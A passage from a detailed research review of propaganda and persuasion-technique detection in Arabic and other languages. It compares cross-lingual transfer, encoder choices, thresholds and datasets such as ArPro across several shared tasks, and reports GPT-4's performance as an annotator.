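However, label shift can't explain the failure by itself. Recall depends only on how a model handles actual propaganda spans, so making propaganda more common does not lower it. Da San Martino and colleagues trained their network on the same mix of sentences, and its recall was 21.1 on English articles, compared with 1.8 on Arabic tweets for the model trained on the translated corpus. The text itself must therefore have differed too. Most likely this difference lowered the model's scores for propaganda somewhat, and training on many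 neutral sentences had already made those scores so low that almost none were still high enough for a prediction.

The change in the text could well be partly a change of genre. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, trained classifiers on English news, tweets or political speeches and tested them on the other kinds. They balanced the classes and used only English, but the classifiers still did much worse on other kinds of text than on the kind they were trained on. The tweets are weak evidence because the propaganda tweets came from a Russian influence operation in 2016 and the ordinary ones were random tweets from June 2009, so a classifier could have separated them by topic or date. They also used older models than mBERT.

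The English spans are also longer. Loaded language averages 24 characters in the English corpus and 10 in the Arabic training tweets, and name calling averages 26 and 14. Arabic spelling usually leaves out short vowels, which accounts for some of the difference, but a model that has learned to mark longer spans will lose precision on the tweets. In addition, 17 of the 125 dev_test spans are smears or glittering generalities, which are not on the English list of techniques. Their absence limits recall to about 86%, which explains very little of a score below 2%.

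A tendency to make too few predictions is also a poor explanation for the result after further training on Arabic tweets. The model that started from the full translated corpus had a precision of 21.0 and a recall of 18.4, which implies about 110 predictions. That is more than the model trained only on tweets made, so the 504 tweets had corrected the tendency, but more of the predictions were wrong. Without the propaganda-free sentences, the F1 was 29.2, almost the same as the 29.8 from tweets alone. Those sentences therefore caused the drop, but Mittal and Nakov's experiment doesn't show how.

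They did not train on only the untranslated English sentences that contain propaganda, which would have been the fairest test of whether mBERT can transfer the task from English to Arabic. The zero-shot score of 2.8 reflects the change of genre and the surplus of neutral sentences as well as the change of language, and the results for translated text suggest that language was not the main obstacle.

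### Did English data help the winning team?

Samir and colleagues used translated English data to identify the techniques in whole tweets, so they didn't need to project any spans for this task. Their first classifier, a simple one based on word counts, reached a micro-F1 of 44 but scored zero on most techniques, many of which had only a few training examples. The mix of techniques also differed between the three sets of labelled Arabic tweets, so they merged the sets and divided them again more evenly, but the rare techniques were still rare. To get more examples, they machine-translated sentences from the English data of the 2020 competition into Arabic and converted the technique names to those on the Arabic list. This added 3,938 sentences, almost eight times the number of training tweets.

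They then fine-tuned five AraBERT models on different splits of the data, averaged the five probabilities for each technique, and output every technique with an average above 0.4.

This system won by 4 points, but Samir and colleagues report no results for it without the English data and leave such comparisons to future work. The only internal evidence is that the configuration selected by their automatic search used 70% of the translated sentences. This suggests that the sentences did no serious harm on the development data, but it doesn't show that they helped, because the paper does not report a score for 0% or whether the search included that option.

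Other teams' results with AraBERT offer a rough comparison. Mittal and Nakov reached a micro-F1 of 59.4 with it, without English data. Chavan and Kane (2022), in *Large Language Models for Multi-label Propaganda Detection*, tried four versions of AraBERT and scored between 50.8 and 54.2. The winning score of 64.9 is clearly higher, but the English data is only one possible reason. Samir and colleagues also trained on more Arabic tweets, tuned their settings, combined five models and used a lower threshold than the 0.5 in Mittal and Nakov's system. A lower threshold produces more labels, which may help because loaded language and name calling are so common in these tweets. Combining models may have added less, since Chavan and Kane's score rose only from 59.0 with their best single encoder to 59.7 when they combined five.

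The macro-F1 scores show no sign that the translated sentences helped most with the rare techniques, as they should have. The winning system scored 18.5, while Mittal and Nakov's AraBERT model, trained only on Arabic tweets, scored 18.7. The winner's advantage must therefore lie mostly in the common techniques. Chavan and Kane had no success with the rare techniques either. When they repeated the tweets containing them, their model's micro-F1 fell from 56.5 to 52.5.

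Samir and colleagues also used the translated data for spans and came last of the three teams, with 23.2 against Attieh and Hassan's 39.6. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the English data either. They started from a different model, already fine-tuned to find names in Arabic text, and they do not explain how they transferred the span labels to the translations. When a span had two labels, they also discarded the more common technique, which probably lowered their scores on loaded language and name calling.

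## Six training languages and three unseen ones: European news in 2023

In the 2022 transfer experiments, the training and test data differed in language, kind of text and list of techniques, so nobody could measure the effect of language alone. SemEval-2023 Task 3, a competition held the next year, came closer to isolating that effect because its organisers, Piskorski and colleagues, used only news articles and a single list of 23 techniques. Teams received labelled articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. They had to name the techniques in new articles in those six languages and in Spanish, Greek and Georgian, for which they had no labelled training data.

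The newly collected articles date from 2020 to mid-2022, come from mainstream and alternative outlets, and cover topics such as COVID-19, climate change, abortion and migration. Systems worked on one paragraph at a time and did not have to find the spans. The official measure was micro-F1.

The training figures below come from Falk, Eichel and Piccirilli (2023), in *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, and count only paragraphs that contain a technique. The other figures come from Razuvayevskaya, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*.

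| Language | Training paragraphs | Test articles | XLM-R pretraining text, billion tokens | Best micro-F1 in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,761 | 54 | 55.6 | 37.6 |
| French | 1,694 | 50 | 9.8 | 46.9 |
| German | 1,253 | 50 | 10.3 | 51.3 |
| Italian | 1,746 | 61 | 5.0 | 55.0 |
| Polish | 1,233 | 47 | 6.5 | 43.0 |
| Russian | 1,246 | 72 | 23.4 | 38.7 |
| Spanish | 0 | 30 | 9.4 | 38.1 |
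| Greek | 0 | 64 | 4.3 | 26.7 |
| Georgian | 0 | 29 | 0.5 | 45.7 |

The best scores average 45.4 for the six languages with training data and 36.8 for the three without. But Georgian, which had no training data, scored higher than English, Polish and Russian. English scored lower than every language except Greek, although it has more than twice as much training data as any other language.

The English training data may be part of the problem, because the organisers reused an older corpus for it. According to the counts Falk and colleagues give, it has no examples of appeal to time, appeal to values, consequential oversimplification or questioning the reputation. These four techniques make up 14% to 17% of the labels in each of the other five languages, so a model trained only on the English data will miss at least that share.

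### One language or six

Wu, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, compared three ways of training on the development data, which has labels in all six languages. They trained one model on each language alone, one mBERT model on all six together, and, for each test language, an mBERT model on the other five. The single-language models were also mBERT, except the English one, which was the English-only RoBERTa. The scores are micro-F1, averaged over three runs for the first two columns.

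| Language | Trained on this language only | Trained on all six | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.2 | 31.8 | 21.6 |
| French | 40.5 | 43.4 | 35.8 |
| German | 36.9 | 40.9 | 28.0 |
| Italian | 43.4 | 47.5 | 34.3 |
| Polish | 28.9 | 30.2 | 21.7 |
| Russian | 31.5 | 37.5 | 18.6 |

Joint training improved results by 1.3 to 6 points in every language except English. The English result is hard to interpret because the two models differ in their pretraining as well as in their fine-tuning data.

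The last column is less encouraging for transfer. Training on about 1,250 labelled German paragraphs gave a better German model than training on some 9,700 paragraphs in five other languages, and the same pattern holds for all the other languages. Russian had the largest drop, losing half its joint score when it was left out of the training data, even though the related Polish was still included. Polish lost 8.5 points when it was left out and Russian was included. However, these models were small, and the competition results suggest that XLM-R large transfers better.

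Wu and colleagues also found that adding paragraphs without any technique to the training data improved the scores in every language. Mittal and Nakov found the opposite when they trained on translated English news and tested on Arabic tweets. The results probably differ because the 2023 training and test articles were more alike. Slightly more than half of the training paragraphs contain a technique, and if the proportion in the test articles is similar, including the neutral paragraphs leads the model to predict "none" about as often as it should.

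### Choosing the threshold

The most successful team, from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, came first in six of the nine languages, including Greek and Georgian. In *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023) describe their system, a single XLM-R large model fine-tuned on all six training languages together. They considered the labelled data too scarce to train a separate model for each language. They also compared XLM-R with RoBERTa large, which they trained and tested on English translations of the same data.

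On the development data, XLM-R scored 45.1 and RoBERTa 40.4. Hromadka and colleagues then lowered the probability threshold for outputting a technique to 0.29, which raised the scores to 48.7 and 45.8 and shrank XLM-R's lead by more than a third. Before this change, the best system combined the two models and output every technique that either had found. Combining models this way produces more labels, much as lowering the threshold does, and with the lower threshold XLM-R alone did slightly better than the combination.

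A low threshold suits micro-F1, which equals 2 × correct labels / (predicted labels + true labels). If the model outputs one more label with probability *p* of being right, the numerator grows by 2*p* on average and the denominator by 1. This raises the score if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is about half the F1 if the model's probabilities are accurate. For an F1 of 0.487, it would be 0.24, not far from the 0.29 that worked best in practice.

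Hromadka and colleagues couldn't tune the threshold directly for languages without labelled data, so they left two of the six languages out of training and treated them as unseen. The best threshold for these two was 0.25. They attribute the lower value to the model's lower confidence in languages it was not fine-tuned on. But under the formula, a lower F1 also lowers the best threshold, even if the model's confidence is accurate. In the final system they used 0.30 for the six training languages and 0.28 for the others (0.26 according to their appendix), expecting the extra training data to make the model more confident.

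The same experiment suggests that poorly matched vectors for different languages explain at most part of the accuracy lost in transfer. RoBERTa processed everything in English translation, so it did not need matching vectors. It still did much worse on the languages left out of training, although its loss was smaller than XLM-R's. Hromadka and colleagues suggest that persuasion techniques differ somewhat between languages, even after translation. Differences in topics or between groups of annotators could also explain the drop.

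In the competition, Wu and colleagues translated the Spanish, Greek and Georgian test articles into English and applied a RoBERTa base model trained only on the original English data. It scored 27.5, 17.4 and 24.9 respectively, far below the KInIT system's 38.0, 26.7 and 45.7. But the KInIT model was also larger and had training data in six languages, so the gap doesn't show that translating the test articles is a bad idea.

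### The language of the training text, or its content?

After the competition, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates these factors. They fine-tuned XLM-R large separately on the English data alone, on the data from all six languages translated into English, and on the same data in the original languages. They always tested on untranslated articles, so in the first two setups every language except English was a zero-shot test. The table gives the average micro-F1 of three runs.

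| Test language | English data only | Six languages, translated into English | Six languages, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.0 | 42.2 | 34.9 |
| French | 28.9 | 42.5 | 45.9 |
| German | 29.1 | 43.2 | 52.1 |
| Italian | 33.6 | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| Polish | 23.4 | 37.8 | 40.4 |
| Russian | 22.9 | 36.2 | 40.9 |
| Spanish | 26.1 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Greek | 16.2 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Georgian | 29.4 | 36.8 | 42.6 |

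Transfer from English worked much better here than it had with the Arabic tweets. The English-only model scored 34.0 on English and averaged 26.2 on the other eight languages, with almost the same score on Italian as on English. This may be because naming the techniques in a paragraph is easier than finding their spans, XLM-R large is a stronger encoder than mBERT, and the training and test texts were both news.

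The second column shows how much of the gain from joint training depends on the content of the added data. With the translated data, the model still trained only on English text, but its average on the other eight languages rose from 26.2 to 38.9. Training on the originals raised it to 42.7, so the translated data closed about three quarters of the gap between English-only and joint training. For Italian, a model trained without labelled Italian sentences came within two points of one trained with them.

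Razuvayevskaya and colleagues attribute the gain from the translated data to the larger number of examples, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The translated articles also contain examples of the four techniques missing from the English corpus, and for the five languages other than English, they come from the same collection and annotation effort as the test articles. A new English corpus of the same size might help much less.

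The same examples raised the English score to 42.2 when translated into English, but only to 34.9 in their original languages. (The paper's text names French as the language that does better with translated data, but its figures show that English did, as did Spanish by a small margin.) The English score may have been lower with the original languages because the jointly trained model learned the quirks of each language's labels, such as the absence of "questioning the reputation" in English, and repeated them on the test articles. With everything in English, the model would have had no easy way to distinguish the paragraphs that came from the older corpus.

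The first column can also be roughly compared with the competition system that Wu and colleagues trained only on English. Without translation, XLM-R large scored 26.1 on Spanish, 16.2 on Greek and 29.4 on Georgian. The smaller RoBERTa scored 27.5, 17.4 and 24.9 on translated articles. Neither approach has a clear advantage.

### Translation and back-translation

Falk and colleagues, a Stuttgart team that competed as NAP, instead used machine translation in two ways to enlarge the training data. Translating a labelled French paragraph into German, for example, gives an additional German paragraph with the same labels. Back-translation then turns the German into French again, which gives a paraphrase of the original. Back-translation through all the available languages increased the training set from 10,933 paragraphs to 57,585.

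They trained XLM-R large on six versions of the training data and compared the F1 of every technique in every training language. Back-translation consistently improved the scores, but translation alone lowered them. The effect varied greatly between techniques but hardly at all between test languages.

The difference surprised Falk and colleagues because both methods use the same translation programs. But translation, unlike back-translation, carries the label frequencies of one language into another. Loaded language makes up 31% of the labels in the English training data and 8% in the German, so translating English paragraphs into German makes the technique seem far more common than it is in the German articles. Translation also added little new content here, because the model was already training on the originals. This may be why it hurt results in the Stuttgart experiment but helped in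 the one by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, where translated articles were added to an English-only training set.

Falk and colleagues also asked native or near-native speakers to judge, in small samples, whether the techniques were still present after translation. The judges found loaded language in about 85% of the relevant translations into English, but only 52% of those into German. They also failed to find it in over 70% of the original German paragraphs that had the label, so the test can't separate any weakening of emotional language by translation from disagreement about what counts as loaded language.

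In the competition, the team combined several models and chose a threshold for each language on development data. They do not report scores with a fixed threshold or compare joint training with separate models for each language, though they did try training on pairs of related languages, with mixed results. Their system came first in French, but in English it scored 26 and came 15th of 23. In Georgian it scored 41 and came third, even though their translation software did not support Georgian.

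### Why did Georgian do so well?

Of the three unseen languages, the KInIT and Stuttgart systems both scored highest on Georgian, then Spanish, then Greek. Closeness to the training languages does not explain this order. Spanish is closely related to French and Italian, which were in the training data, while Georgian belongs to a different language family from the other eight and has its own script. XLM-R's pretraining data also contains only 0.5 billion tokens of Georgian, about a ninth as much as Greek and a sixth as much as Arabic. The amount of pretraining text is no better a predictor for the six languages with training data, since Italian has the least of the six and the highest score.

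The share of frequent techniques doesn't explain the ranking of the six training languages either, although a large share can raise micro-F1. Loaded language, name calling and doubt make up 57% of the training labels in Italian, but also 56% in English and 55% in Russian, which have the two lowest scores of the six. In German, which came second, they make up 41%. This share can't be calculated for Georgian because the organisers had not released the test labels by April 2024. However, Falk and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 31 for Georgian, second only to French in their results and well above Spanish (18) and Greek (16). The Georgian score therefore probably doesn't depend on one or two common techniques.

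The small test set is a more serious concern. The average lengths of articles and paragraphs imply about 160 paragraphs for Georgian, 330 for Spanish and 950 for Greek. (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues give 640 for Georgian, four times as many as its 29 articles would contain at those lengths.) The training data has about one label per paragraph, so the Georgian test set may have fewer than 200 labels. If each label is treated as an independent trial, the margin of error is 7 or 8 points either way for the best Georgian score, about 5 for Spanish and 3 for Greek. By this rough estimate, chance could explain Georgian's lead over Spanish but not its 19-point lead over Greek. The agreement between teams is little extra evidence, because they all used the same 29 articles.

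A small test set makes a score less certain but doesn't raise it on average, so something else must explain the gap between Georgian and Greek. The Georgian articles may be easier. The competition also included a task on whether an article is reporting, opinion or satire, and on that task the jointly trained XLM-R scored 83.3 on Georgian, 47.1 on Spanish and 40.8 on Greek. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Georgian set contained no satire, the hardest category to recognise. A lack of satire can't explain the result for persuasion techniques, but it shows how much a score can depend on which articles are in a set of 29.

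Comparing different training data on the same test articles avoids this problem. When Razuvayevskaya and colleagues replaced the training data in the six original languages with English translations, scores fell by 5.8 points on Georgian and 4.1 on Greek but rose by 0.6 on Spanish. Perhaps training on several languages helps most with languages unlike English. The evidence is weak, because there were so few Georgian articles and scores varied by about 3 points between runs on the translated data, but the pattern would matter for Arabic if it held.

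### Slavic languages in 2025 and a browser tool in 2026

BSNLP's *Dectection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* describes a 2025 competition that changed both the language and the kind of text. The test data consists of parliamentary debates and social media posts in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish, Russian and Slovene. Systems receive marked fragments of text and have to decide whether each contains a persuasion technique and, if so, which of 25 it is.

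The organisers refer teams to labelled training data from earlier competitions, which they say covers three Slavic languages, Bulgarian, Polish and Russian. A Croatian result would therefore usually depend on transfer from other languages. It would not isolate the effect of language, however, because much of the earlier data is news and the 2023 labels lack the two techniques added for 2025. The organisers made macro-F1 an official measure alongside micro-F1.

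The Sheffield classifier is now part of a tool for journalists. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, an assistant inside a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The assistant highlights sentences that contain persuasion techniques, and users can change the confidence threshold with a slider. Milner and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 23.7 ± 5.0 and a micro-F1 of 41.8 ± 8.6 for the classifier over nine languages.

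These are the figures that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues reported for the jointly trained XLM-R on the 2023 test articles, not a new measurement. The ± 8.6 matches the spread between the nine languages, from 26.7 for Greek to 55.1 for Italian, so the average is a poor guide to any one language. The low macro-F1 means that the classifier is unreliable for many of the rarer techniques. The extension's interface is also available in Arabic, but the test did not include Arabic.

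## Training on Arabic itself: Arabic and multilingual encoders compared

Transfer from English is useful only if it works nearly as well as training on Arabic labels, or improves results when combined with them. In 2022 there were 504 labelled Arabic tweets to train on. By 2024 there were thousands of labelled news paragraphs, and the teams in two competitions had trained models on Arabic labels alone.

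Their results also help to show whether zero-shot transfer is limited by the multilingual encoder it requires. If mBERT and XLM-R do worse than AraBERT when all three are trained on the same Arabic labels, transfer has a disadvantage unrelated to the English training data.

### ArPro and the shortage of Arabic labels

ArPro, a collection of Arabic news paragraphs published in 2024, was the largest Arabic dataset of its kind at the time. Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2023) describe building it in *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation*. They sampled 2,800 articles from more than 600,000, in proportion to each outlet's share, and split them into paragraphs. A program removed near-duplicates and badly formed text. Three trained annotators then marked each paragraph independently, using the list of 23 techniques from the 2023 European competition, and two more experienced annotators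 revised the marks and settled the final labels.

The result can be set beside the English corpus of 2019.

| | English corpus, 2019 | ArPro, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 451 articles | 8,000 paragraphs |
| Outlets | 48 | More than 300 in the source collection |
| Words | About 350,000 | About 277,000 |
| Techniques on the list | 18 | 23 |
| Labelled spans | 7,485 | 17,521 |
| Share of loaded language | 34% | 59% |
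| Share of name calling | 17% | 11% |

ArPro has somewhat fewer words than the English corpus but more than twice as many labelled spans, which weakens the argument that English must supply the labels. Larger English collections exist, such as the 51,000 articles behind *Proppy*, but their labels are based on the outlet and don't identify propaganda techniques. The argument still holds for other kinds of Arabic text, because ArPro consists of news, nearly all in Standard Arabic, with a little dialect in quotations.

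English labels would not help much with the rarest techniques either. ArPro has only 25 examples of straw man, and the English corpus has only 15.

Annotators also marked ArPro more densely than the English corpus, with about 63 spans per thousand words compared to about 21. Arabic needs fewer written words for the same content, but this can hardly explain a threefold difference. A model trained on the English labels would probably mark too little in ArPro, as happened with the Arabic tweets of 2022.

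Annotators do not agree closely on these spans. Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam report a gamma score of 0.546, where gamma measures agreement on both boundaries and labels and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Some of a model's apparent errors are therefore probably matters of opinion.

### The 2023 competition: is there any propaganda?

ArAIEval, a competition on Arabic text, succeeded the 2022 competition. *ArAIEval Shared Task* (Hasanain, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes its first edition, which had a binary task, a technique-naming task and two further tasks on disinformation. For the first two tasks, the training and development data combined the 2022 tweets with paragraphs from news pages that had spread or denied claims later checked by Arabic fact-checkers. There were 2,427 texts for training, 259 for development and 503 for testing.

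Each text in the binary task has exactly one correct label, so micro-F1 equals the share of texts a system labels correctly. Multiplying it by the number of texts gives the number labelled correctly, which makes the differences between teams easier to judge.

| Place | Encoder in the submitted system | Micro-F1 | Correct out of 503 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MARBERT | 76.34 | 384 |
| 2 | Arabic-BERT, four models combined | 75.75 | 381 |
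| 4 | MARBERT v2 | 75.15 | 378 |
| 5 | AraBERT v2 | 74.95 | 377 |
| 7 | mBERT | 74.55 | 375 |
| 8 | AraBERT, MARBERT and AraELECTRA, by vote | 74.16 | 373 |
| 11 | AraBERT | 72.37 | 364 |
| – | "Yes" for every text | 65.81 | 331 |
| 13 | Multilingual DistilBERT | 65.81 | 331 |
| 14 | XLM-R | 64.02 | 322 |

The mBERT system in *Frank at ArAIEval Shared Task* (Azizov, Li and Liang, 2023) got nine fewer texts right than the winner. With 503 texts, the margin of error for a score of 75 is almost 4 points either way, so the ranking gives no good reason to prefer MARBERT to AraBERT, or either of them to mBERT.

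Ojo, Adebanji and colleagues (2023) used XLM-R and scored lower than a program that always answered "yes" would have, although their paper, *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task*, calls the approach "potent". The encoder is probably not the main reason for the low score. The team in 13th place had submitted a small multilingual model whose micro-F1 and macro-F1 both equal those of the constant "yes", so the model must have given that answer every time. That team later obtained its best score on the test set after replacing the model with XLM-R. Ojo and colleagues had also weighted the two classes to compensate for their imbalance, which pushes a model towards the rarer answer, "no".

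The competition gives only limited evidence on the other parts of these systems. Combining models had no obvious benefit, since a single MARBERT model beat one combination of four models and another of three. The winning model, however, was also trained to tell tweets from news. Another team found that neither extra artificial examples nor more network layers on top of AraBERT improved accuracy. Most teams cleaned the text before training, so the ranking can't show how much cleaning contributed.

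One team added English by having GPT-3.5 describe each Arabic text and its tone in English. The team then encoded the description with the English-only RoBERTa and joined the result to MARBERT's vector. This system came sixth, with 74.75, just behind five teams that used only Arabic encoders.

### Naming the techniques in 2023

Lamsiyah, El Mahdaouy and colleagues (*UL & UM6P at ArAIEval Shared Task*, 2023) won the technique-naming task with a version of AraBERT further pretrained on tweets, scoring 56.7 micro-F1 and 21.6 macro-F1. After comparing three Arabic encoders, they chose MARBERT v2 for the binary task, but the third-placed team found AraBERT better than MARBERT on both tasks. The best Arabic encoder seems to depend on the task and the training method.

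The best score in 2022 was higher, at 64.9. Hasanain and colleagues conclude that the 2023 task was much harder, but add that the datasets may not be comparable. Giving every tweet the same two labels would have scored 60.2 in 2022. On the 2023 test data, giving every text the labels loaded language and name calling would score about 40. The 2023 winner therefore beat this kind of baseline by about 16 points, compared with about 5 in 2022.

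The only multilingual system in this ranking was again DistilBERT, with a micro-F1 of 45.2 and a macro-F1 of 5.7. The six teams above it scored between 53.5 and 56.7, and those whose encoders are known all used Arabic ones. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, so its low score reflects its size as well as its multilingual training.

### The 2024 competition: finding the spans

In 2024 the organisers replaced both tasks with span detection. The overview by Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2024), again titled *ArAIEval Shared Task*, describes a dataset of about 9,000 texts. The dataset combines news paragraphs, collected and annotated in the same way as ArPro, with the older tweets and new ones about events in Gaza. Loaded language makes up 62% of the labels in the test set. As in 2022, the official score gives credit for partial overlap.

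None of the six participating teams submitted a system based on MARBERT or XLM-R. The table also includes two results on the same test set from outside the competition. Riyadh and Nabhani (2024), in *Mela at ArAIEval Shared Task*, trained AraBERT on the competition data after the deadline, and Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam trained a large AraBERT on ArPro.

| System | Encoder | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
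| CUET_sstm, 1st | Arabic-BERT | 30.0 |
| Mela, 2nd | mBERT | 28.3 |
| MemeMind, 3rd | AraBERT v2 | 27.7 |
| Nullpointer, 4th | AraBERT v2 | 25.4 |
| SussexAI, 5th | AraBERT | 12.3 |
| SemanticCuetSync, 6th | CAMeLBERT, an Arabic encoder | 7.8 |
| Riyadh and Nabhani, after the competition | AraBERT v2 | 39 |
| Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam | AraBERT v0.2 large | 40.6 |
| Random answers | – | 1.5 |

How a team used its encoder evidently mattered more than which encoder it chose. In the official ranking, mBERT did better than AraBERT, but the AraBERT systems' scores ranged from 12.3 to 40.6, a spread far wider than any gap between encoders.

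The number of labels allowed per token may have affected the scores. The systems that scored 39 and 40.6 predict each of the 23 techniques separately, so one word can belong to several spans. The first- and third-placed teams instead used beginning-inside-outside tags, which usually allow only one label per token. Mittal and Nakov's network has the same limitation.

The probability threshold may be another explanation. Using development data, Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 and from 5 to 30 training rounds, and settled on a threshold of 0.25 and 30 rounds. That threshold is close to the 0.29 that worked best for XLM-R on European news. Their model was also larger than the usual AraBERT, but size can't be the main explanation, because Riyadh and Nabhani came within two points of its score with AraBERT v2.

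The amount of training data explains little. Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam trained on 6,002 news paragraphs and no tweets, while the competitors had 6,997 paragraphs and tweets. But the news paragraphs in the test set closely resemble those in ArPro, since both come from the same large collection of articles.

SussexAI may have scored low because it tried to balance its training data by cutting neutral words outside the spans. Mittal and Nakov had gained from removing neutral sentences in the 2022 experiments, but here the training and test texts already had a similar mix, so removing neutral text could easily make a model mark too much.

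### Reading mBERT's earlier layers

Riyadh and Nabhani's experiment is the closest comparison of Arabic and multilingual encoders on spans. mBERT has 12 layers, and a classifier normally receives the output of the last one. Riyadh and Nabhani attached their classifier to the 12th, 10th or 8th layer and compared the test-set results with those from AraBERT's 12th layer. They trained all the models on the Arabic competition data.

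| Encoder and layer | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, 12th | 15 | 62 | 24 | 6 |
| mBERT, 10th | 19 | 53 | 28 | 9 |
| mBERT, 8th | 24 | 52 | 33 | 10 |
| AraBERT v2, 12th | 30 | 58 | 39 | 17 |

Moving down four layers raised mBERT's F1 by 9 points. The three layers ranked in the same order on the development data, with scores of 26, 29 and 32, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in the test set. Riyadh and Nabhani submitted the 10th-layer model because of the deadline, but the 8th-layer model would have won the competition.

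A plausible explanation is that mBERT's last layers specialise in guessing masked words, its pretraining task, while earlier layers keep more generally useful information. However, the gain came entirely from precision, and recall fell by 10 points. Recall divided by precision roughly measures how much text a model marks relative to the annotators, and this ratio is about 4 for the 12th layer and 2 for the 8th. A higher threshold would also have made the 12th-layer model mark less text, and might have produced part of the same gain.

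This can't explain AraBERT's lead, because AraBERT has both higher precision and higher recall than the best mBERT model. The size of the lead is less certain, since it is 15 points if both encoders use their last layer but 6 if mBERT uses its 8th. Riyadh and Nabhani did not try AraBERT's earlier layers, which might have improved its scores too, or any mBERT layer below the 8th, where mBERT's scores might have kept rising.

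Some of mBERT's errors were small or debatable. In a sentence about a judge "in terrorism cases", the annotators had marked "terrorism" as name calling, and the model marked "terrorism cases". In another sentence, it marked "finding solutions to all the issues and obstacles" as exaggeration. The annotators had not, but Riyadh and Nabhani considered the model's answer reasonable.

Mittal and Nakov's 2022 network also used mBERT. Given these results, a zero-shot system that uses mBERT's last layer may be weaker than necessary even before the language changes. But the results come from training on Arabic labels, so they don't show which layer transfers best from English.

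### XLM-R and AraBERT on ArPro

In *MultiProSE*, Al-Henaki, Al-Khalifa and colleagues (2025) added sentiment and emotion labels to the 8,000 paragraphs of ArPro and trained models on each kind of label. The propaganda task is binary. They trained AraBERT and XLM-R on the same cleaned text with the same settings and averaged six runs of each, so this comparison isolates the effect of the encoder much better than a ranking of teams does. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and averaged three runs.

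| Model | Propaganda, micro-F1 | Propaganda, macro-F1 | Sentiment, micro-F1 | Emotion, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 76.9 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| XLM-R | 68.3 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 73.3 | 84.2 | 75.0 |

About 63% of the test paragraphs contain propaganda, so answering yes every time would give a micro-F1 of 62.9. XLM-R improved on that by 5 points and AraBERT by 14. Al-Henaki and colleagues suggest that XLM-R did worse because it is multilingual and not trained specifically for Arabic.

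That can't easily account for the whole gap, since XLM-R was only 4 points behind on sentiment and 3 on emotion on the same paragraphs. Failed training runs could explain the difference. If two of XLM-R's six runs had produced a model that always predicts yes, as the DistilBERT run did in 2023, the other four would have averaged about 71 on micro-F1 and 70 on macro-F1. AraBERT would still lead by about 6 points, but XLM-R would look less reliable rather than much less capable.

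The 2022 and 2023 competitions provide mixed evidence that Arabic encoders are better for this task, although Riyadh and Nabhani regard it as consistent. In Mittal and Nakov's comparison on the 2022 tweets, XLM-R's micro-F1 was 1.5 points higher than AraBERT's, and mBERT was competitive in the 2023 binary task. Controlled comparisons on larger datasets favour AraBERT, by 6 points or more on spans and 9 on the binary task. When a zero-shot system based on mBERT or XLM-R scores below AraBERT trained on Arabic labels, the encoder alone may account for roughly this much of the gap.

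### GPT-4 as an annotator

Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam also asked whether a language model could take over some of the annotators' work. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. They gave it no solved examples, and tested it on the 6,002 training paragraphs of ArPro in three roles:

- As an annotator, it received the paragraph and the list of 23 techniques, and had to find the spans itself.
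- As a selector, it also received the names of the techniques that the three human annotators had found, but not the spans.
- As a consolidator, it received all the spans and labels from the three annotators and chose among them.

GPT-4's micro-F1 was 5.0 as an annotator, 13.7 as a selector and 67.1 as a consolidator. The first two scores are low partly because GPT-4 often quoted the right words but gave the wrong character positions. When a program looked up the first occurrence of each quoted phrase instead, the scores rose to 11.7 and 29.7. The consolidator's score hardly changed, because GPT-4 copied those positions from the human annotators. That score also doesn't measure detection, since the annotators had already found the spans.

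The more useful test was to train AraBERT on GPT-4's labels and compare the result with training on the human ones.

| Labels used to train AraBERT | Span F1, ArPro test | Span F1, 2024 competition test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as annotator | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4 as selector | 23.6 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4 as consolidator | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| Human consolidators | 38.7 | 40.6 |

With GPT-4's consolidated labels, AraBERT lost 5 points on ArPro and 7 on the competition data, and would still have won the 2024 competition. GPT-4 could therefore have replaced the two human consolidators with a moderate loss of accuracy, but not the three annotators, because it did this well only when given their spans.

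## English training data and Arabic meme captions, 2024

*SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer on the short captions in memes. The English collection had 10,000 memes, and teams received 8,500 of them with labels. The test sets had 1,500 texts in English, 436 in Bulgarian, 259 in Macedonian (which the organisers call North Macedonian) and 100 in Arabic. The organisers provided no labelled examples in the last three languages and did not name those languages until the test phase, when teams had a week to submit their answers.

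In the text-only part of the competition, teams had to identify which of 20 techniques each meme's text contained. The memes came mainly from public Facebook groups about politics, vaccines, COVID-19, gender equality and the war in Ukraine, though some of the Arabic and Macedonian ones came from Instagram. The training and test texts were therefore of the same kind, unlike in the 2022 experiments.

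### Credit for the right family

The organisers arranged the techniques in a hierarchy under three families: ethos (appeals to character), pathos (appeals to emotion) and logos (appeals to reasoning). Name calling and smears, for example, are in the ad hominem group under ethos. Some techniques belong to more than one family.

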